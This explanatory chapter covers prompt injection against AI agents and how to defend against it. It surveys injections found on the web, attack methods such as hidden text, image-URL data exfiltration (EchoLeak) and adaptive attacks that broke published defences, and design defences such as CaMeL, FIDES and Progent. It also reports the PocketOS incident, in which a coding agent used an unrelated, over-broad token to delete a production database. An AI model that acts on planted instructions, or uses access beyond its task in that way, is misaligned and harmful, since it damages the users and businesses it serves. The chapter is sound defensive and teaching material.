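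Designers also have to decide what the system does when its sources disagree. If two checks each give the wrong result on 2 percent of honest claims, they will conflict on about 4 percent, and the shop can pass those claims to staff. A car can't wait for a person to decide, so its designers have to choose the less harmful mistake, which at a doubtful junction usually means slowing down. Attackers can exploit this rule too, by planting false signs that make cars stop for no reason.

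### Prompt injections on real websites

A language model can't check an email against a second sensor, and an attacker can write a malicious one without any mathematics. People are already planting instructions for AI systems on the open web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. After manual checks, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About eight pages in a million in the October 2025 collection contained an injection.

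Most of these were crude. More than half tried to disrupt whatever read them, usually by instructing it to output nonsense. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 asked for good reviews, citations or other favourable treatment. Only 13 tried to steal data, and their main targets were customer-support agents like the invented shop's.

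Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, though the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Some cases are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a deployed ad checker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

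These searches probably make attackers look less skilled than they are. Both Google and Khodayari et al. began by looking for known phrases, so they would miss an instruction that was worded differently. A website can also show the planted text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. When software had reduced a page to plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs, and the smallest models in 8 percent. When the models received the page's underlying code, the rate was 1.1 percent. The rate was probably lower because the code shows that a line was hidden, while plain text makes it look like part of the article. 87 percent of the injections were hidden from human readers, for instance in comments in the code or in letters the same colour as the background.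 In six runs a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

The invented shop can use this result. Before converting an email to plain text, its software should delete anything a human reader would not see. This takes almost no effort and prevents attacks that rely on hidden text, but it does not stop a customer who types the instruction openly.

### Marking text and ranking instructions

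The simplest defence against visible instructions is to tell the model where each part of its input comes from. Software can put delimiters around the customer's email and add a standing instruction not to obey anything between them, or it can mark the trusted text instead. If the delimiter is always the same, an attacker can type it and appear to end the email early, so the software should choose a new random one each time. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the trusted request after the untrusted text so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

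Marking takes an afternoon to set up and can be used with any model. But it depends on the model responding to the marks, which ordinary models have had little training to do.

Developers can supply some of that training with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the possible sources of an instruction. The operator's standing instructions typically come first, then the user's messages, then tool results and other outside content. Developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. In the invented shop, a rule that refunds need an order number would outrank an email claiming that the rule no longer applies.

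A model trained this way can still follow the wrong source. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained with such a hierarchy. Existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, on a success scale from 0 to 1. Newer models may do better, but even with better training, a hierarchy gives a model no way to tell an honest claim from a false one. When a customer asks for a refund that the rules allow, no higher instruction conflicts with the request, whether or not the customer's claim is true.

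### Training on separated inputs and on preferred answers

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, combines marking with training. Its name is short for structured queries, after the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection. A program in front of the model puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separate slots, divided by reserved markers that it deletes from the data if anyone has typed them there. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data slot sometimes contains a planted instruction. The correct answer always responds to the instruction slot alone. Training minimises

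−log P(correct answer | instruction, data with a planted instruction)

so the model learns to produce the answer it would have given without the attack.

SecAlign, a later method, also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example has two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and the training widens the gap between them. A common loss for this kind of preference training is

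−log s(β × (r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ measures how much more likely the good answer has become since training began, and r₂ does the same for the hijacked answer. (Each is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.) The function s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely, when the hijacked one becomes less likely, or both.

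Neither method gives SQL's guarantee, because the fine-tuned model still reads both slots as one sequence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, Meta-SecAlign, also train on planted instructions that people wrote by hand or filled in from templates. An attacker can write instructions that differ from those examples.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that inspects text before the model reads it or checks the model's output. Many detectors are small language models trained on harmless requests and known attacks to score how suspicious a text looks. The invented shop could add one without changing its own model.

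MELON, a more elaborate detector, monitors the agent's behaviour. It runs the agent once as usual, then again with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call can't have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes it to an instruction in the data. This roughly doubles the computation needed for each task. The method also works better for agents whose instructions come from a trusted user than for the shop, where the refund request is itself part of the untrusted email.

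Too many false alarms can make a detector unusable. Suppose two of the shop's 2,000 daily emails are attacks and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Even if it caught both attacks, staff would also have to read about 20 legitimate emails a day. That is bearable, but at 5 percent they would have to read about 100. The shop should also pass flagged emails to a person instead of deleting them, since a supplier's message with a planted line may also contain a delivery date that the shop needs.

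A detector can score well on standard tests and still have a serious weakness. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector called Attention Tracker that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on common benchmarks. It missed 69 percent of the attacks on another benchmark, and after a trivial change to those attacks, it missed all of them.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In the largest test of these methods, a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind examined twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks not adapted to the defence. The team instead tested each defence against an attacker who knew how it worked and kept trying.

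Their attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system reacts, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first computed directly which changes to the text would help. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes. The third kept the best attempts and had a language model vary them. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed to find attacks by hand. The team set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could hold at all.

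Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the trusted request | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains on separated inputs | Success in every case tried |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on preferred answers | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% success |
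| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret test phrase | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The known attacks in the fixed tests succeeded far less often, as rarely as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching and 2 percent against Meta-SecAlign. The other two defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and failed in 98 and 100 percent of tests.

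On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office procedure, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each one on the benchmarks its own developers had used. Their attackers also had advantages that a customer of the invented shop would lack. For example, the automated search had access to each detector's confidence score, while a customer sees only whether the refund arrives. The shop can maintain that difference by never telling senders why it held an email. But a patient attacker can still practise in private on the public model behind the assistant and on any detector the shop has downloaded, with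 as much feedback as they like.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite further evidence from separate tests, in which adaptive attacks scored between 0.80 and 1.00 against StruQ on the 0-to-1 scale, and 0.46 and 0.88 against the original SecAlign on two benchmarks.

### Casual attackers and newer training

Most attackers are less determined than that. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Narisetty and colleagues likewise argue that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, not that they always fail. Khodayari and colleagues found that just 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections they collected from real websites, so even a simple filter would stop most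 of them. Their search worked much like such a filter, however, so the figure overstates how well one would perform. A shop that drops its detector because experts can beat it would also let in simple attacks, such as lines copied from a forum, that the detector could have blocked.

Newer training methods may also improve defences against skilled attackers. In adversarial training for agents, a developer runs an automatic attacker against a model, collects the attacks that work and trains the model to resist them. He and colleagues started from the puzzling result that, in their experiment, a stronger attacker produced a weaker defence. An attack tool called PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the practice tasks against a small model, about twice the rate of a rival tool, RL-Hammer. Yet after the model was trained on PISmith's attacks, up to 47.5 percent of new attacks succeeded against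 it, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that PISmith had produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, and that the final test had only 40 tasks. The two percentages therefore represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. He and colleagues think this is partly because an attack tool keeps rewording a trick once it works. The model then gets thousands of examples of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to the others.

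Their own method, PIPETTE, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives the attack tool an extra reward when a new successful attack does not fit any known component. When training the model on these attacks, PIPETTE assigns credit to individual tokens, so that training can discourage the words that help the attacker and keep the ones that help the user. If training only rewards or punishes a whole task, the model can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished.

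In AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated office tasks, attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on 0 to 10 percent of tasks, depending on which of three models they attacked. Zorz adds that the team used the same 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model on them. The main model's completion rate on ordinary tasks also rose slightly, from 61.86 to 64.95 percent.

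These results are much better than the 96 percent success rate that adaptive attackers reached against Meta-SecAlign in the same environment, though the models and attacks were different. They don't yet show that the problem is solved. Even zero out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 percent. The models were small, and no human competitors took part, although people had beaten every defence in the earlier study. He and colleagues also describe collecting the attacks against the original model, before the defensive training starts. Adversarial training for images instead searches for new attacks after every update, and Nasr and colleagues think this repeated search is why it works.

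Tests may also overstate how well defences work for agents like the invented refund assistant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that most benchmarks give the agent its complete task in the user's request. A defence can score well on them by making the agent ignore everything else it reads. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark in which the agent must use what it reads to decide what to do, as the shop's assistant must. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Text filters were fast but failed against sophisticated attacks. Some defences that check actions raised costs to as much as three times the normal level, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

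The invented shop should still delete hidden text, mark the customer's words and install a detector, because together they take little work. When it next replaces its language model, it can look for one whose developer trained it against varied attacks and published how well it resisted adaptive attackers. But it should keep its limit of eight refunds an hour however well the new model scores, because the limit holds even when an email gets past all these defences.

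## Limiting what an agent can do once it has been misled

Designers can assume that some emails will fool the language model and build the rest of the agent, including the refund limit, with that in mind. This assumption is sensible because attackers can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for how often planted instructions misled Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, during coding work. The attack succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but a customer of the invented shop can send a hundred emails for free.

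### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs for its current task. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 list of design principles for secure computers. The invented refund assistant has to pay refunds, but only about 100 orders qualify on a normal day. The shop could have the payment system accept a refund only if the warehouse has recorded the goods as returned or the carrier has recorded damage. A misled assistant could then get refunds paid only for those orders.

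Software can also withdraw an agent's permissions while a task is running. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, and compares each with an otherwise identical agent whose model never obeys planted text. It gives a computer-checked proof that the misled agent reveals nothing to the attacker that the other agent would not, provided that by the first untrusted read, software has permanently withdrawn every tool that planted text could call. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. If software withdraws the tools any later, the model can misuse them before then.

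This would severely limit an agent like the shop's, which has to reply to emails after reading them and so can't give up its email account beforehand. It needs a check on each action instead of a ban.

A reference monitor is a small, fixed program that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. James Anderson set out three demands for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, and they still make a good checklist:

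- It must run every time. In the invented shop, only the monitor should hold the payment credential, so that no other route leads to a payment. Cline's agent had such a route, through the storage it shared with the publishing job.
- It must be tamperproof. The assistant must not be able to change the policy, or the database fields that the policy relies on.
- It must be small enough to verify. A few hundred lines of ordinary code can meet this demand. A second language model that judges each action cannot, and an attacker may be able to fool it as well.

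### Labels for trust and secrecy

A monitor that sees only the requested action can't determine which data led to it. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling data and copying the labels to anything that software or a model derives from it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied the technique to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

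In its simplest form, the trust label has two values, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. If z is derived from x and y, only people on both lists may read it:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the invented shop, customer A and the staff may read A's order, while customer B and the staff may read B's. Only the staff may read a message that draws on both orders. The monitor can therefore stop that message from going to A without interpreting its text.

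Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data. The second allows data to leave the system only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. This second rule limits what a misled agent can reveal, though it doesn't stop planted text from triggering an action.

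Labels spread quickly because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context window influenced a model's output. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the software has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted. This can prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93.3 percent of the tasks that involved Slack, a workplace messaging service, but only 20 percent with labels and rules added.

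### Two models with separate powers

Willison proposed a way around this problem in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools. Untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them. When an email arrives, the software stores the body and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as EMAIL-1. The privileged model can then have the quarantined model summarise EMAIL-1 and the software send the summary to a manager, without receiving the email body or the summary itself. An attacker can still corrupt the summary but can't add a tool call.

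Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a looser version on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents. Their first agent read emails and could only store a summary. The second could send email but saw only the summary. They took 22,899 attacks from a public competition and kept the 649 that had fooled a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
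|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, summary in fixed fields | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, summary in fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The first row is 100 percent only because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had succeeded against the single agent. A model's output varies from run to run, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try against the same agent. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the benefit of all three defences.

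The zero also depends partly on how the second model happened to respond. With both measures in place, material from the attack still reached the summary in 63.7 percent of cases, and a program that looked for suspicious phrases only recorded them and did not block any. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive being summarized.

### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the privileged model's plan into a computer program:

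1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program with every step of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a step needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter has a quarantined model extract it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy for that tool. The calendar tool, for example, might accept only trusted attendees.

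Planted text can change the values that pass through the program, but it can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the text.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84 percent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For the invented shop, a language model bill of 20 dollars a day would rise to about 56 dollars.

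The loss can be much larger with a weaker model. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for an undefended agent. They gave the privileged model three attempts instead of ten to save compute, but they put the original CaMeL paper's figure at only about 35 percent. CaMeL is useful only if the model can write a correct program without seeing the data, which is hard.

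### FIDES and small answers

CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planning model read hidden data when necessary. It hides a tool result only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted. If the planning model reads hidden untrusted text, the monitor treats the whole conversation as untrusted from then on and blocks consequential actions.

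The planning model can often avoid this by asking the quarantined model for a very small answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The software fetches the emails and hides them.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers one question, whether anyone has requested a meeting. The software allows only "yes" or "no".
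3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second hidden item.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that item, still without having read it.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from a list of n options carries log₂ n bits. That is too little to hide an instruction in, so the owner can let such an answer influence an action even though it comes from untrusted text. An attacker can still request a meeting that nobody wants and choose who attends.

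FIDES allowed no real attacks on AgentDojo with its rules switched on. With the rules off, hiding data still cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to 21. The rules are therefore essential, and hiding data mainly helps the agent get more done under them. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | No defence | Labels and rules | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
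| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beats labels and rules alone by an average of 8 percentage points. For an owner deciding whether to add any defence, the first column is the more relevant comparison, and it shows a large loss. A better model recovers some of that loss. With OpenAI's o1, which is trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

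### Progent's changing rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check between an agent and its tools without changing the agent itself. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Because the right rules depend on the task, a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information.

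In the main example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from a colleague, Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. One of the jobs is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the rules narrow to allow posts only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to do so, the call fails because no rule allows it to send email, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

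An attacker could also try to mislead the model that drafts the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new set of rules P′ with the old set P. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change would allow something new and needs approval. Only 6 percent of the changes in the AgentDojo tests did.

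Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, even though every change that loosened its rules was approved automatically in the tests. Keeping the initial rules unchanged reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When people reviewed the initial rules and every change that loosened them, the rate was zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewers had a strong awareness of security.

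Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, averaged over three runs. An attack designed to persuade the rule-writing model to allow the harmful call succeeded in only 2.6 percent of cases. Its softer wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the weakness of the attack could explain the low figure as much as the defence does. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent and increased the number of model calls about 15-fold.

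The test was independent of Progent's developers, but Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same approach. Nobody seems to have tested these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve defences they broke. An attacker can't get past a fixed rule by rewording a sentence, but might find a harmful action that the rules allow.

### One malicious email in the invented shop

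None of the published designs exactly fits the invented refund assistant, because the assistant's requests come from customers instead of a trusted user. If the shop strictly applied the first rule of FIDES, it could never pay a refund based on an email. The shop can still adopt the separation of models, the small answers and the monitor, and use its own records to make the final decision.

Suppose customer A bought a vase for 30 dollars and received it intact. A writes that it arrived broken and adds planted instructions to refund 100 dollars and to include the delivery address from customer B's order in the reply. An undefended assistant might do both. With separate powers, the email would take this route:

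1. The mail software checks that the message really comes from A's address. It labels the body as untrusted, hides it and lists A and the staff as its readers.
2. A fixed plan, written by the shop, has the quarantined model fill in a form with three fields. These are the type of request, the order concerned and the reason. The software offers four types, four reasons and a list of A's own orders.
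3. The email fools the quarantined model completely. It selects "refund", the vase and "arrived damaged". The form has no field for an amount or for another customer's address, so those two demands go no further.
4. The planning software requests a refund for the vase. The monitor looks up the order and finds that A paid 30 dollars, that the carrier recorded no damage and that the warehouse has received no return. It refuses the payment and passes the claim to staff.
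5. A program sends A a standard reply saying that a member of staff will look at the claim.

If A has eight past orders, the form has 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 possible versions, or seven bits of information. However long or clever A's email is, it can only select one of those 128 versions.

The monitor would still protect the shop if something went wrong earlier, for instance if a programmer let the planning model read the email. It would catch a request to refund 100 dollars because that is more than the price of the vase. A reply containing B's address would fail the secrecy check because A is not permitted to read the address.

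### Fixed plans against replanning

The invented shop can fix its plan in advance because every refund takes the same few steps. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, argues that a general-purpose agent often can't plan every step in advance. Suppose somebody asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them, but the service has moved to a new address, so the planned request fails. The agent needs to look up the new address, but with a fixed plan it can only repeat the request. Debugging is harder still to plan, because each test result determines what to do next.

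Xiang and colleagues see two problems with adding branches for expected failures to a fixed plan. They argue that nobody can list every failure in advance, and that an attacker who controls a result may be able to choose which branch the agent follows.

They find a similar weakness in fixed policies. CaMeL's payment policy, as they summarise it, requires the recipient to come from the user and to be allowed to see all the payment details. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy would block the payment because the recipient's details come from the email, not the user. But if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page could raise the amount, and the policy would still allow the payment because it checks only the recipient.

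If plans and policies have to change during a task, Xiang and colleagues think a language model is sometimes needed to tell good changes from bad ones. They would show that model only a structured comparison of the old and new plans, never the raw web page or email. They criticise Progent for feeding unrestricted tool results to the model that revises its rules. Progent's solver catches any change that would let the agent do more, but somebody still has to decide whether to approve it. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model in this role rules out a complete guarantee of security. They would settle for making easy attacks fail and difficult ones take a lot of effort.

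Hu and colleagues tested limited communication between two agents on 232 software repairs. An exploring agent read the bug report, which anyone could have written, and sent hints of at most 100 characters to a second agent that could change the code. The idea is that a short hint can point to a bug but has little room for a persuasive attack. The second agent fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs with hints, about as many as an undefended agent, and none without communication. Simple attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time against the undefended agent and never when the agents used hints. Each repair cost about twice as much with hints as with the undefended agent.

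Hu and colleagues then designed an attack against this system. It took over the exploring agent completely, and in 11 of the 232 repairs (4.7 percent), the second agent carried out the harmful action. They repeated each of these 11 attacks five times, and none succeeded again. The result is still poor for an agent that can delete files, and they offer no formal guarantee.

The two sides are partly discussing different agents. Xiang and colleagues explicitly leave out agents with predefined workflows, such as the invented shop's agent. The shop can tolerate some disruption. If the supplier's parcel-tracking service changes its address, the fixed plan will fail and staff will have to answer some emails by hand until a programmer updates the plan. A coding agent would be of little use if it stopped at every unexpected error, so its owner has to accept a weaker guarantee and keep it away from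 valuable credentials.

### Wrong labels, side channels and unguarded exits

Labels only protect an agent if they are correct. For example, a programmer might label the invented shop's whole order database as trusted, forgetting that it includes delivery instructions written by customers. The agent would then trust anything a customer wrote there. A trusted user can also paste in a stranger's text, which may then be wrongly labelled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. It would be safer to treat it as untrusted, so that a forgotten label blocks a legitimate action instead of allowing a harmful one.

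FIDES's clean score on AgentDojo is also partly due to ideal labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test the rules, but the owner of a real system doesn't know in advance where every attack will arrive.

Even correct labels do not stop leaks through side channels, in which an agent's behaviour reveals information that its messages do not contain. Suppose the invented assistant checked a supplier's web page only when a customer had an unpaid bill. The supplier could learn about the bill from the visit. FIDES tracks the data that goes into each tool call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing such leaks would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two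 side channels in their own system, including one that used error messages.

Data can also leak through a channel that nobody thought to block. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. An outsider could email planted instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put internal data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

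The secrecy rule in FIDES covers this case in principle, since an unknown web server is not on any list of permitted readers. But as published, FIDES checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. Copilot's data left through a reply. Costa and colleagues note that a system can check replies too when it needs to. EchoLeak therefore fails Anderson's first requirement, that the monitor must run every time. The invented shop should list everything that software does with the assistant's text, such as loading images or previewing links. It can send replies as plain text and have a program add any links.

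### Manipulation that breaks no rule

If customer A smashes the vase's box before the carrier collects it, the carrier may record the damage, and the monitor will then approve the refund. The system has followed every rule, and no instruction has misled the model. Least privilege still lets an agent do its job, so it can't stop someone from getting the agent to do that job for a false reason.

Shi and colleagues place attacks that sway an agent's choice between valid options outside Progent's scope, such as a seller tricking an agent into favouring the seller's product. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo, which steered the agent towards a different hotel, because an attacker who controls the hotel listings could change them and even a person could not tell. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the test, but the 1.0 percent success rate doesn't cover them.

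Text can also do harm without any tool call. A quarantined model may write a false summary that a manager acts on, or a reply that presents a customer's refund as certain. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the model produce an empty summary. The owner can require the text, as well as the action, to be based only on trusted data, but then the agent can't summarise a stranger's email. The invented shop avoids part of the problem by sending a standard reply whenever money is involved.

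### Approval prompts and their limits

Most of these designs pass the cases they can't settle to a person. This works only if the person reads the request, and frequent prompts train people to click through. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count how many approvals each design needs. They used OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

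| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels and rules forbid the action | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is the study's own extension of FIDES, in which the planning model is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. The study assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so it measures how often an agent interrupts people but not how well they decide.

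Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data as trustworthy instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can read the email and endorse it once rather than answer ten prompts. But a careless endorsement can let through ten harmful actions, so this method suits short texts that the user will actually read.

The scope of each approval matters as much as how often a person is asked for one. Dongol examined an agent that needs the user's approval each time it sends a message. If the approval covers any use of the sending tool, a misled model can use the approval to send private data instead of the message the user wanted. An approval should therefore cover one exact call, which for the invented shop means one order, one amount and one recipient. Even then, a misled model can guess the approved message and try to send it early, and an attacker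 who can see when messages are sent may learn whether the guess was right.

An attacker may also try to influence what the person approving an action sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of approval screens to future work but suggest showing where the data came from and whether it is trusted. In the shop example, the monitor should fill in the screen from the order database, because a misled model could describe a false claim as routine. The customer's own words can appear below, labelled as the customer's.

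The shop's records can also keep the number of prompts low. If the records are enough to decide 85 of the day's 100 refunds, staff have only 15 to judge, which takes about half an hour. To check that staff are still reading the claims, the shop can add a few each week that it knows are false. If staff approve those, the shop should send them fewer prompts or lower the hourly limit.

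## Preventing accidental damage between AI systems and other software

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker and without breaking any rule that software enforces. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, lost its production database in nine seconds while an agent was trying to fix a login problem. No account of the incident mentions planted text or an intruder.

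### How PocketOS lost its database

Most of the known details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post from the following day. Railway, the hosting company that stored the database, gave its own version in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April, a Friday. In Crane's account, it happened like this:

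1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the product for testing changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
2. To do that it needed an access token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
3. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. Without Crane's knowledge, it also allowed every other operation, including deleting the live database.
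4. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they went too. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Railway confirms that the token covered the whole account and that its API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also thought the recent backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

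Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that Railway recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on the Monday. But on the Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

News reports gave a lot of attention to the agent's "confession", a text in which the model lists the safety rules it broke and says it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation, and it may not match what led to the deletion. Crane says the project's instructions included explicit safety rules. If so, the incident is good evidence that a written rule can't replace a check in the software that carries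 out the command.

### A safeguard for each link

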